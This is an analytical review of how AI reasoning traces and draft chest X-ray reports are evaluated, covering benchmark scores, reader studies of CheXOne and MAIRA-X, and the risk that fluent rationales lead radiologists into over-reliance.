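Suppose the reference trace has four observations: a blunt left costophrenic angle, fluid with a curved upper edge, no pneumothorax and a normal heart. A model's trace includes the blunt angle, the normal heart and a clear right lung, all of which agree with the report. Its factuality is 3/3, its completeness 2/4 and its effectiveness 2/3, so its RadRScore is (1 + 0.50 + 0.67)/3 = 0.72.

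ChestX-Reasoner's results varied by task:

| Task | Factuality | Completeness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one disease is present | 0.682 | 0.240 | 0.661 |
| Choose one disease from four | 0.751 | 0.430 | 0.688 |
| Choose one combination of diseases from four | 0.778 | 0.520 | 0.597 |
| List all abnormalities, with no options given | 0.588 | 0.282 | 0.415 |
| Compare with an earlier X-ray | 0.706 | 0.259 | 0.698 |

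The traces were much better at avoiding false observations than at including relevant ones. They contained about half of the reference observations on the best task and about a quarter on yes-or-no questions. A trace can be entirely true and still omit a finding that would have changed the diagnosis. CheXOne's raters scored only factuality and causal support, so their ratings provide little evidence about omissions.

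Factuality and effectiveness were lowest when the model had to list abnormalities without answer options. In multiple-choice questions, the options show which findings to discuss. All of CheXOne's rated traces come from multiple-choice questions, so its reasoning might be worse on an open task.

Averaged over the tasks, ChestX-Reasoner scored 0.531, GPT-4o 0.472 and Qwen2VL-72B, a much larger general model, 0.407. Part of this lead may be due to style, because ChestX-Reasoner learned from traces that GPT-4o had mined in the same way as the reference traces. Completeness and effectiveness both give a model more credit for choosing the same observations as the reference, so a sound argument that relies on different observations would lose points.

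A model can evidently also answer these questions well without writing anything that scores as reasoning under RadRScore. CheXagent-3B, an earlier chest X-ray model, came within about three percentage points of ChestX-Reasoner's overall accuracy, but its reasoning scores were close to zero.

Comparing whole observations should help with the PICC line, since "tip in the superior vena cava" and "tip in the internal jugular vein" mean different things. However, the rule that gives credit for unreported normal findings, as written, makes no exception for normal observations that the report contradicts, so a trace that described the line as "normally positioned" could get credit. GPT-4o might detect the contradiction when it compares the texts, but the rule does not require it to.

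The scoring method has some error of its own. Fan and colleagues' mined traces averaged only 0.82 for factuality before filtering, even though GPT-4o had access to the report when it wrote them. Either GPT-4o added observations that were not in the report, or the matching step missed some that were.

Both groups tested ChestX-Reasoner, so its results also help in interpreting the two factuality scores. It scored close to CheXOne's 0.173 when Zhang and colleagues counted shared entities, but between 0.588 and 0.778 on RadRScore's factuality measure. The two groups used different questions, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules, especially the credit for unreported normal findings. Neither score is the percentage of statements that are true.

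### Using another model to check the image

Scores based on reports inherit the reports' omissions. Another approach is to give a VLM the image and ask whether each statement fits it. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on PET/CT, a cancer scan that combines CT images with a map of where a radioactive tracer collects in the body.

Their benchmark has just over a million pairs of images and statements. Some of the statements are true, and others contain a plausible error, such as an organ from another part of the body, an abnormality that is not there, a wrong measurement or a different disease. The model has to identify the false ones. Two numbers describe its performance. Recall is the share of false statements that it rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

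F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o scored 0.98 on statements about which organs were visible, 0.73 on whether there was an abnormality, 0.69 on its features and 0.71 on the diagnosis. Statements about features and diagnoses matter most in a reasoning trace, and on these GPT-4o did only slightly better than a model that rejected every statement would. Half of these statements in the benchmark are false, so such a model would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

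Nguyen and colleagues then added a short rationale, written by either a language model or a clinician, that sounded clinically plausible but was wrong. The table gives the recall of five models.

| Model | No rationale | Language model's rationale | Clinician's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| MedM-VL 3D | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
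| Med-Flamingo | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| MedM-VL 2D | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Every model accepted more of the false statements when they came with a clinician's rationale, although the change was tiny for MedM-VL 2D. The language model's rationales slightly raised the recall of both Gemini models but cut Med-Flamingo's from 0.84 to 0.24. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' rationales were more persuasive because they resembled the medical text in the models' training data.

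Even without rationales, the models were poor at identifying false statements, and their precision was about 0.5 or lower in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a precision of 0.50 without a rationale, so half of the statements it rejected were true. If the test contained equal numbers of true and false statements, it rejected about 96% of each. The rationales therefore led models that already distinguished poorly between true and false statements to accept more statements, which is a smaller loss than the drop in recall suggests.

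The result is still a reason to be cautious about using a VLM to grade reasoning traces, because a trace is a fluent rationale for its answer. It may be safer to show the checking model one statement at a time, without the surrounding argument. RadRScore doesn't have this weakness, since GPT-4o compares the trace with the report rather than the image, but it depends on the report being correct.

### Giving the same answer eight times

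To measure CheXOne's self-consistency, Zhang and colleagues ran each of the 500 questions eight times at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that introduces randomness into the choice of words. Each run could produce a different trace and a different answer. The score is

S_sc = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is the number of answer options and pᵢ is the share of runs that chose option i. H is the entropy, which is 0 when all runs agree and largest when they are spread evenly over the options.

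Suppose a question has four options, and the model chooses A in seven runs and B in one. Then p is 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B. With logarithms to base 2,

H = −(0.875 × log₂ 0.875 + 0.125 × log₂ 0.125) = 0.169 + 0.375 = 0.544

Since log₂ 4 = 2, the score is 1 − 0.544/2 = 0.73. Other splits give:

| Answers in eight runs | Self-consistency |
|---|---|
| 8 for one option | 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.50 |
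| 2 for each of the four options | 0 |

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times scores 1. Zhang and colleagues accept that the score measures robustness and not the quality of the trace, and they consider it together with accuracy. CheXOne did well on both measures.

A model could also score 1 on self-consistency without using its trace at all. Suppose that in case A, where a chest drain was enough to make the model answer yes, the model calls the costophrenic angle blunt in seven of its eight traces and sharp in the other. It still answers yes all eight times because of the drain, so it scores 1.

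A model that does base its answer on the trace would, with the same eight traces, answer yes seven times and no once. The question has two options, so log₂ K = 1 and the score is 1 − 0.544 = 0.46, less than half that of the model that ignored its trace. To match that model's score of 1, it would have to describe the angle the same way in every run.

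## AI-drafted reports compared with resident-written reports

Zhang and colleagues report that CheXOne's draft reports were comparable to or better than residents' reports in 55% of cases. This result comes from a reader study, modeled on the reporting process in a teaching hospital, in which radiologists wrote, edited and compared reports under set conditions. The ratings of CheXOne's reasoning came separately, from multiple-choice questions.

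### How the study worked

Zhang and colleagues randomly selected 80 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR test set. Five residents and six attendings took part. Each reader had 20 cases in each setting, and the cases overlapped between readers.

| Readers | Task |
|---|---|
| Residents | Write a report from scratch |
| Residents | Edit a CheXOne draft |
| Attendings | Edit a resident's draft |
| Attendings | Edit a CheXOne draft |
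| Attendings | Compare a resident's draft and a CheXOne draft for the same X-ray |

A web page showed the X-ray, the exam indication and any draft. Readers edited the draft in a text box, and residents who wrote from scratch started with an empty one. The software timed each report. It showed the questions about the draft only after readers had submitted the report, to avoid distracting them.

Readers indicated whether they edited the draft for content, style, or both, or whether it needed no editing. They also rated how strongly they agreed that the draft helped answer the exam indication, made writing more efficient, and made interpreting the X-ray more efficient. These ratings use the same −10 to 10 scale as the trace ratings, where 5 means "agree".

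For the comparison, attendings saw the two drafts in random order, labeled A and B. They chose the better one or called them comparable.

According to the paper, the readers didn't know who had written the drafts. Blinding could matter only for the attendings, because the residents edited only CheXOne drafts. Some readers may have had an interest in the result, because some or all of the eleven radiologists were probably among the 14 authors credited with work on the reader study.

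The paper doesn't make clear whether a reader could see the same X-ray in more than one setting. A resident who had already written a report on an X-ray would edit a draft report on it faster, regardless of where the draft came from.

### How long the reports took

| Task | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Residents write from scratch | 178.6 s | 116.6 s |
| Residents edit a CheXOne draft | 64.9 s | 34.2 s |
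| Attendings edit a resident's draft | 61.2 s | 50.2 s |
| Attendings edit a CheXOne draft | 68.3 s | 39.6 s |

Residents saved 113.7 seconds per report, or 64%. With p below 0.0001, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The saving could be smaller in practice, because the residents in the study typed their reports and many radiologists dictate theirs. Dictation would probably shorten the 178.6 seconds without an AI draft more than the 64.9 seconds with one. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies include a comparison with speech recognition.

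The times also include looking at the X-ray. A resident who edits a draft can check only what the draft says instead of searching the whole image, so some of the time saved may come from a less thorough search. The paper doesn't report whether the final reports were correct, so its results don't rule this out.

Attendings took 7.1 seconds longer with CheXOne's drafts than with residents' drafts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p > 0.1). Zhang and colleagues conclude that saving residents time does not shift work to attendings.

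However, the study didn't time the sequence that this conclusion describes, in which a resident edits the AI draft and an attending then reviews the result. The attendings appear to have received CheXOne's drafts directly. The study's times give the following totals for each way of working:

- **The resident writes and the attending edits:** 178.6 + 61.2 = 239.8 seconds.
- **CheXOne writes and the attending edits:** 68.3 seconds, with no resident involved.
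- **CheXOne writes, the resident edits and the attending reviews:** 64.9 seconds plus a review of unknown length.

The review might take less than 68.3 seconds because the resident has already corrected some mistakes, but it might need more care than usual if residents tend to accept what the draft says.

### What the attendings changed

| Attendings' edits | CheXOne drafts | Residents' drafts |
|---|---|---|
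| None needed | 25% | 30% |
| Content only | 20% | 20% |
| Style only | 28% | 25% |
| Content and style | 27% | 25% |

Attendings changed the content of 47% of CheXOne's drafts and 45% of residents' drafts. The paper gives missed findings and misjudged severity as examples of content changes. It doesn't separate serious mistakes from trivial ones, so CheXOne's mistakes could be more or less dangerous than the residents' despite the similar rates.

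Attendings gave CheXOne's drafts a mean rating of 4.80 for answering the exam indication, and gave residents' drafts 5.15. Both means are close to "agree", and the difference was not significant. The residents gave CheXOne's drafts 5.33.

The paper also lists the mean ratings of five attendings separately:

| Attending | CheXOne drafts | Residents' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9.50 | 9.75 |
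| 3 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The ratings depended much more on the attending than on who wrote the draft. Attending 2's ratings were close to "strongly agree" for both kinds of draft, while attending 1's were about halfway between neutral and "agree". None of the five attendings rated CheXOne's drafts higher on average than the residents' drafts, although the differences were mostly tiny.

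Residents agreed that CheXOne's drafts made writing more efficient (5.66) and, less strongly, interpretation (3.90). Attendings gave lower scores to both kinds of draft. For writing efficiency, they gave CheXOne's drafts 2.50 and residents' drafts 3.50. For interpretation efficiency, they gave 2.33 and 1.95. Neither difference between CheXOne's and residents' drafts was significant.

### What "comparable or better in 55%" means

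In the blind comparison, attendings preferred CheXOne's draft in 30% of cases and the resident's in 45%, and judged the two comparable in 25%. The 55% in the abstract adds the ties to the cases where they preferred CheXOne's draft. By the same method, the resident's draft was comparable or better in 70% of cases.

Because ties count as successes, the benchmark for CheXOne's 55% is higher than 50%. If attendings compared reports from two equally good residents and again called 25% of the pairs comparable, each resident would win half of the remaining 75%. Each would then be "comparable or better" in 37.5% + 25% = 62.5% of cases, which is above CheXOne's 55%.

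A sign test can estimate whether the residents' lead might be due to chance. It ignores the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven as the one observed. The paper doesn't state how many comparisons the attendings made. If all six completed 20 each, there were 120:

| Result | Share | Number out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXOne's draft preferred | 30% | 36 |
| Comparable | 25% | 30 |
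| Resident's draft preferred | 45% | 54 |

A fair coin tossed 90 times would split 36 to 54, or more unevenly, about 7% of the time, so p is about 0.07. If only the five attendings with published ratings made the comparisons, the split would be 30 to 45 and p would be about 0.11. Neither is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The test assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful because the cases overlapped. If a resident wrote a poor report on one X-ray, every attending who saw that pair would be likely to prefer CheXOne's draft. A standard correction for this is

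effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of comparisons, m is the number of attendings who judged each pair, and ρ is the correlation between their judgments. In an extreme case, all six attendings judged the same 20 pairs. With a correlation of 0.3, the 120 comparisons would provide as much information as 120 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 48 independent ones, and p would rise to about 0.2.

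The residents' drafts were therefore ahead, but the study is too small to establish whether they were better or the two kinds of draft were equally good. Attendings preferred CheXOne's draft in 40% of the 90 comparisons that were not ties. Even if those comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 50%. At 50%, the two kinds of draft would be equally good, while at 30%, attendings would prefer the resident's draft more than twice as often as CheXOne's.

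### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Zhang and colleagues rely on non-significant differences several times, including for the attendings' editing time and their ratings of the drafts. A p value above 0.1 means that, if there were no real difference, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear in more than one in ten such studies. A small study can easily give this result even when there is a real difference.

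The editing times show how much remains uncertain. If attendings edited 120 drafts of each kind and the times were independent, the standard error of the 7.1-second difference is

√(39.6²/120 + 50.2²/120) ≈ 5.8 seconds

and the 95% confidence interval is 7.1 ± 11.4 seconds. CheXOne's drafts might save an attending about 4 seconds per report or cost about 18.

Researchers need a non-inferiority test to show that a new method is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. Before the study, they choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the methods is on the acceptable side of that margin. An equivalence test sets a limit in both directions, so the interval must also exclude a large improvement.

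CheXOne's drafts would pass a non-inferiority test on editing time with a margin of 20 seconds but fail with a margin of 10 seconds. The right margin depends on the workload. For an attending who reviews 100 X-rays a day, 10 extra seconds per report adds up to about 17 minutes. Zhang and colleagues didn't set a margin, so although they detected no difference, they can't conclude that the drafts are equivalent.

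### A larger study finds a difference

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. They trained it on 3.1 million Mayo Clinic studies, with particular attention to catheters and tubes. Nine radiologists reviewed reports for 600 patients without knowing whether a radiologist or MAIRA-X had written them. Each case received three reviews.

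The human-written reports in this study were the originals from the patients' records. They were probably a harder comparison than the resident drafts used to evaluate CheXOne, because attendings had not yet corrected those drafts.

The reviewers corrected each report and gave it one of three scores: acceptable, an error that makes no clinical difference, or a critical error.

| Result | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
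|---|---|---|
| Sentences acceptable as written | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports with at least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Reports with at least one missing sentence | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with an error in an existing sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reports that need no change | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The abstract calls the rates of critical errors "comparable", but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057). In the CheXOne study, "comparable" describes differences that were too uncertain to be significant. Neither group of researchers defined beforehand how close the results had to be to count as comparable.

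A non-inferiority margin would make the claim about MAIRA-X easier to judge. The difference in critical errors is 1.6 percentage points, or about 16 more MAIRA-X reports with a critical error per 1,000. Treating the two published rates as independent gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.9 points, so MAIRA-X would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points but not one with a margin of 2.

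The size of the gap also depends on who decides which errors are critical. The three most senior radiologists reviewed every case that at least one reviewer had marked as having a critical error, and kept only the errors that a majority of them confirmed. The critical error rate fell from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original reports and from about 4.7% to 3.1% for MAIRA-X. This made the MAIRA-X rate about 2.6 times the rate for the original reports, up from about 1.5 times.

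The senior radiologists were needed because the first reviewers often disagreed. For 82% of the sentences that had an error or were missing, only one of the three reviewers flagged the problem. In one AI report, for example, the tip of a new central venous catheter (a tube in a large vein) was listed in the upper superior vena cava. The first reviewer changed the location to the right brachiocephalic vein, the second wrote that the catheter looped into the right internal jugular vein, and the third accepted the report unchanged.

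If attendings disagree as much as the Mayo Clinic reviewers did, another attending would have corrected some of the 25% of CheXOne drafts that were left unedited and accepted some of the drafts that were edited. The same applies to the residents' 30%, so the disagreement does not favor either source, but it makes the gap of five percentage points hard to interpret.

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier study of Flamingo-CXR, another report-writing model, in which 18% of AI reports had a critical error. They caution that the two studies used different X-rays. MAIRA-X's results come from the hospital system that supplied its training data, and CheXOne also trained on other reports from MIMIC-CXR, so neither reader study shows how good the drafts would be at a hospital whose data the model had not trained on.

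### The verdict depends on the standard

ReachMD, a medical news and education site, describes a study in which seven thoracic radiologists judged the acceptability of reports on chest X-rays from 1,539 people. A report met the standard criterion if it needed no revision or only a minor one, and the stringent criterion if it needed no revision. AI reports were comparable to radiologists' reports by the standard criterion, but not by the stringent one. The comparison covered emergency, health checkup and outpatient X-rays, but not those from intensive care.

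The other two studies have a similar pattern:

| Study | Standard | Human-written | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXOne | No change to the content | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| CheXOne | No change at all | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| MAIRA-X | No critical error | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 points |
| MAIRA-X | No change at all | 84.5% | 79.4% | 5.1 points |

In both studies, the gap grows when the standard is stricter, though the CheXOne figures are too uncertain to be strong evidence of this on their own. A hospital should choose the standard based on how it plans to use the drafts. A few more wording changes matter little if an attending will edit every report anyway, but if the hospital hopes to sign some drafts unchanged, the last row for each study is the relevant one.

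A gap that looks small in percentage points can also be large relative to the original rate. MAIRA-X's rate of critical errors is only 1.7 points higher than that of the original reports, but this is an increase of more than half. The share of reports that need a change is 5.1 points higher, an increase of about a third.

MAIRA-X's 79.4% and CheXOne's 25% can't be compared as measures of how usable the drafts are. The attendings in the CheXOne study also left only 30% of human-written drafts unchanged, and many of their edits were only to style. The MAIRA-X reviewers were looking for errors, and the original reports they reviewed were already finished.

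### Comparisons with X-rays that the model had not seen

Attendings said CheXOne's drafts covered the findings comprehensively, which helped them interpret the X-ray. They also complained that the drafts tended to compare the X-ray with earlier ones, even when the model had only the current one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training reports, many of which describe changes over time. Such comparisons might also have let an attending recognize a CheXOne draft in the blind evaluation.

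The patient's doctor will take a sentence such as "the effusion is unchanged" to mean that someone has compared two images and found the patient stable. If no one compared them, the attending radiologist has to find the earlier X-ray and check, or delete the sentence.

A separate analysis in the paper's supplement appears to contradict the attendings. It uses GREEN, an automatic method in which a language model compares a draft with the radiologist's report and counts matching findings and six types of errors. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 100 reports from ReXGradient, another public collection, and compared CheXOne with MedGemma, a medical VLM from Google. The supplement gives these averages per report:

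| Count | CheXOne | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Matched findings | 2.35 | 2.27 |
| False findings | 1.54 | 1.04 |
| Missed findings | 2.22 | 2.76 |
| Wrong location | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Wrong severity | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Comparison that is not in the radiologist's report | 0.02 | 0.18 |

CheXOne made only about two unsupported comparisons in 100 reports. Zhang and colleagues call this strong robustness, but it is hard to reconcile with the attendings' complaint.

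Part of the explanation may be that GREEN counts a comparison as an error only if it is missing from the radiologist's report. Suppose the radiologist had an earlier X-ray and wrote that the heart size was unchanged. If CheXOne writes "unchanged" without having seen the earlier image, GREEN counts no error. An attending who has only the current X-ray would object to that comparison.

The two results also come from different data. CheXOne was trained on 140,000 reports from ReXGradient as well as those from MIMIC-CXR, and it may have learned to use fewer comparisons for X-rays that look like ReXGradient's. Counting the comparisons in the drafts that the attendings edited would have been a direct test.

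On the other GREEN counts, CheXOne misses fewer findings than MedGemma but reports more false ones. The five types of errors in the table add up to almost the same total for both models, 4.11 per report for CheXOne and 4.21 for MedGemma. Zhang and colleagues argue that CheXOne's balance of errors suits a first examination, because a radiologist or a further scan can rule out a suspected abnormality. This is reasonable if the radiologist checks every finding, but each false one takes time to check, and any that remain in the final report could lead to unnecessary tests.

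GREEN also suggests far more errors than the attendings corrected. It counted an average of 1.54 false and 2.22 missed findings per draft, while attendings changed the content of fewer than half of the drafts they edited. The X-rays were different, so the figures can't be compared exactly. The gap may be partly because GREEN scores drafts against one radiologist's report as if it were the full truth, while an attending may not think a draft needs to include every finding. Attendings who edited a draft in about a minute may also have overlooked some of its mistakes.

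### Whether the radiologists saw the reasoning

The study interface showed the X-ray, the exam indication and the draft report. The paper's description and illustration of the interface include no reasoning trace, so the radiologists who rated, edited and compared the drafts almost certainly judged only the final text.

CheXOne probably wrote a reasoning trace before each draft, because Zhang and colleagues used its reasoning mode by default in their standard evaluations. But two published examples show that the trace and the draft can differ.

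In the first example, the patient has a stent (a supporting tube) in the esophagus. In the reasoning trace, the left pleural space is described as relatively clear, "though a trace amount of fluid may be present". In the draft report, a trace left-sided effusion "is noted". An attending who saw only the draft would not know that the finding had been uncertain.

The second example compares two X-rays. The draft reports that the heart is normal in size and the left lung is clear. The trace doesn't mention heart size or make a separate statement about the left lung, so a reader can't find an argument for either finding there. The trace also suggests that the lung volumes have improved since the earlier X-ray, while the draft reports only that they are still low.

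These are only two examples, but they show that a good draft can come with a poor trace, and that a draft may not convey the information in a factual trace.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the reasoning is a "plausible explanation" for the model's performance gains. The reader study can't test this because it includes no reports that CheXOne drafted without reasoning. Researchers could test it by having the same model draft reports for the same X-rays with and without a reasoning trace, then asking attendings to compare the drafts blind. If the attendings had no preference, the reasoning would not be improving the drafts, even if radiologists rated it highly.

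An earlier study from the same research group shows that a model can do reasonably well without traces. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) introduced CheXagent, which Zhang and colleagues excluded from their assessment of reasoning because it can't produce explicit traces. Four residents and four attendings worked with 50 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each reader edited 20 CheXagent drafts. Residents also wrote 10 reports from scratch, and attendings edited 10 drafts by residents. The readers didn't know who had written a draft, but no one compared two drafts for the same X-ray.

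| Result | CheXagent (2024) | CheXOne (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents write from scratch | 156.4 s | 178.6 s |
| Residents edit an AI draft | 99.9 s | 64.9 s |
| Time saved | 36% | 64% |
| Attendings edit a resident's draft | 83.0 s | 61.2 s |
| Attendings edit an AI draft | 79.7 s | 68.3 s |
| Attendings' rating of residents' drafts for the exam indication | 5.63 | 5.15 |
| Attendings' rating of AI drafts for the exam indication | 4.56 | 4.80 |

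CheXagent, which writes no reasoning, saved residents more than a third of their time, and attendings edited its drafts about as quickly as residents' drafts. In both the CheXagent and CheXOne studies, attendings rated residents' drafts slightly higher for the exam indication, but neither difference was significant. Attendings changed the content of 51.3% of CheXagent's drafts and 47% of CheXOne's.

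CheXOne's larger time saving for residents may reflect better drafts. But the attendings in its study were also about 22 seconds faster with residents' drafts than those in CheXagent's study, so the readers may have worked faster or had easier cases. CheXOne differs from CheXagent in its language model, its larger training dataset and its use of reinforcement learning. Even if its drafts are better, the two studies can't show how much of the improvement comes from writing out the reasoning.

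## What reading the model's reasoning does to radiologists

The radiologists who edited CheXOne's drafts almost certainly didn't see its reasoning, so their times and preferences can't show whether a trace helps or misleads a reader. Testing this requires showing radiologists the trace and recording what they decide. Myronenko and colleagues ran a small study of this kind with NV-Reason-CXR-3B, NVIDIA's model that imitates radiologists thinking aloud.

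### Two radiologists read with NV-Reason-CXR-3B

Two US board-certified radiologists with more than ten years in practice each read the same ten chest X-rays, two normal and eight abnormal. They went through every X-ray three times, with a short distraction in between, always in the same order:

1. Without AI, they dictated a full report and corrected it by hand.
2. They saw a list of the abnormalities that the model had predicted, and could revise their report.
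3. They saw the model's full reasoning and a structured report, which they could paste in, check and edit.

Afterwards the radiologists rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They largely agreed that the traces described key observations correctly, avoided speculation and expressed uncertainty where appropriate, with mean scores of about 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6. The mean was lower, about 3.8, for "The AI identified a relevant finding I initially missed". In one such case, the missed finding was a trachea displaced to the right.

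The radiologists clearly preferred the full output to the list:

| Statement | List of abnormalities only | Full reasoning and structured report |
|---|---|---|
| It reduced my reporting time | Mostly "disagree" | Nearly all "agree" or "strongly agree" |
| It improved my final decision | Generally "disagree" | Mostly "agree" or "strongly agree" |
| I feel more confident in my decision | Mostly "agree" or "strongly agree" | About half a point higher |
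| I would re-examine the X-ray if the AI disagreed with me | Around "agree" or neutral | Mostly "strongly agree" |
| It did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions | High | Higher |

For abnormal X-rays, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to about 2.5 minutes with the full output. Normal X-rays took about the same time either way, because reporting software usually starts from a template for a normal case.

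Myronenko and colleagues conclude that full reasoning traces reduced reporting time, supported error auditing and increased confidence. The time saving is the best documented of these, but the trace may not have caused it. By the third reading, the radiologists had already interpreted the X-ray twice, and they had a finished report to paste. CheXOne's drafts also saved residents time, though the residents apparently saw no reasoning. Also testing the structured report without the trace would have shown what the reasoning contributed.

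The evidence on whether radiologists catch errors in the traces consists of ratings and examples. The radiologists noticed some mistakes, including a tube that the model wrongly reported. But the study doesn't give the number of errors in the traces or the number the radiologists missed, so their detection rate is unknown.

The study also didn't measure the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show whether their extra confidence was justified. The rating for bias can't show this either, because a radiologist misled by the model wouldn't know it.

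Morton's AuntMinnieEurope article *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 223 physicians, 106 of them radiologists. Some of the X-rays came with a visual annotation that explained the advice. Morton reports that the radiologists became more confident with the annotations, but their slight improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

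### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Radiologists can make mistakes with AI advice by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or overriding it when it is right (under-reliance).

Suppose a radiologist checks 100 X-rays for pleural effusion, and the model's answer is right for 80 of them. With the answer alone, the radiologist follows 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Adding fluent reasoning to every answer raises those rates to 90% and 60%. In the table, the first number is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with reasoning.

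| | Radiologist follows the advice | Radiologist overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right (80 X-rays)** | 64 → 72: correct | 16 → 8: under-reliance |
| **Advice wrong (20 X-rays)** | 8 → 12: over-reliance | 12 → 8: correct |

The number of correct decisions rises from 64 + 12 = 76 to 72 + 8 = 80, so a study that measured only accuracy would find that the reasoning helped. But the radiologist now catches 8 of the model's mistakes, down from 12. The gain comes entirely from agreeing more often with a model that is usually right.

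With a weaker model, the same reasoning would do harm. For a yes-or-no question, the change in the radiologist's accuracy is

a × r − (1 − a) × w

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the increase in the share of right answers that the radiologist follows, and w is the increase for wrong answers. Here r is 0.10 and w is 0.20. A model with 80% accuracy gives 0.08 − 0.04, a gain of 4 percentage points. At 60% accuracy the result is 0.06 − 0.08, a loss of 2 points. The break-even accuracy is two-thirds.

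If the reasoning helped radiologists tell right answers from wrong ones, it would raise the first rate and lower the second. Researchers can see this only if they report the two rates separately.

### When a good explanation supports a wrong answer

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did report results separately for right and wrong advice on chest X-rays. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

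For a quarter of the X-rays, participants saw only the suggestion. For the rest, they also saw a short text explanation, a saliency map (which highlights the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction), or both. The text explanations resembled sentences from radiology reports and were much shorter than CheXOne's traces. The model wrote them after choosing the finding, so they could not have produced the answer.

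Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a text explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2% lower with text than with a saliency map, and 7.3% lower than with both.

Three expert radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Participants were most at risk of being misled when the explanation was rated highly but the AI's suggestion was wrong. In these cases, text explanations made them 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation.

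This affects how to interpret CheXOne's factuality ratings, because a trace can correctly describe a hazy opacity in the right lung but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is bleeding. A reader who checks the description against the X-ray will find it accurate, and may trust the diagnosis more as a result. Checking a trace's facts protects against a wrong diagnosis only if the error is in a statement the reader can verify from the X-ray.

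The participants were poor judges of what helped them. They ranked text explanations highest and saliency maps lowest. They also thought the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made the predictions for both. NV-Reason-CXR-3B's favorable ratings may partly reflect the same preference for text.

Participants also took longer when an X-ray came with a text explanation, averaging 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds without one. Radiologists using NV-Reason-CXR-3B saved time overall, but they received a report they could paste as well as an explanation.

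A study in *Radiology* from Seoul National University Hospital found a similar effect among readers of chest images. In news coverage, AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* names Jiyoung Song as the study's leader, but RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* names Taehee Lee. Ten readers worked through 100 teaching cases that included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET. They first chose a diagnosis from several options without help. In a second session, they saw a language model's suggestion and its written reasons.

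The suggestions came from one of two setups. GPT-5 received clinical data and a radiologist's description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the clinical data and the images, and was right in 27%. Because both the model and the input differed, the study can't show how much each contributed to the improvement, though AuntMinnie attributes all of it to the descriptions.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion, with an odds ratio of 0.79, and more likely to accept a wrong one, with an odds ratio of 1.71. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio multiplies them. Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions and reject 20% of right ones. If the ratios apply to one extra point on the five-point quality scale, a one-point improvement has these effects:

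- **Wrong suggestions:** the odds of acceptance rise from 0.67 to 0.67 × 1.71 = 1.14, so readers accept 53%.
- **Right suggestions:** the odds of rejection fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.20, so readers reject 16% and accept the other 84%.

With the 76% model, readers would correctly follow about 3 more suggestions in every 100 cases and wrongly follow about 3 more. With the 27% model, they would correctly follow 1 more and wrongly follow about 10 more. (Not all of those 10 would be new mistakes, since a reader who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong option.)

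In one case, a woman's chest wall mass was a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of the five readers had the wrong diagnosis until the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. All five then chose mucormycosis.

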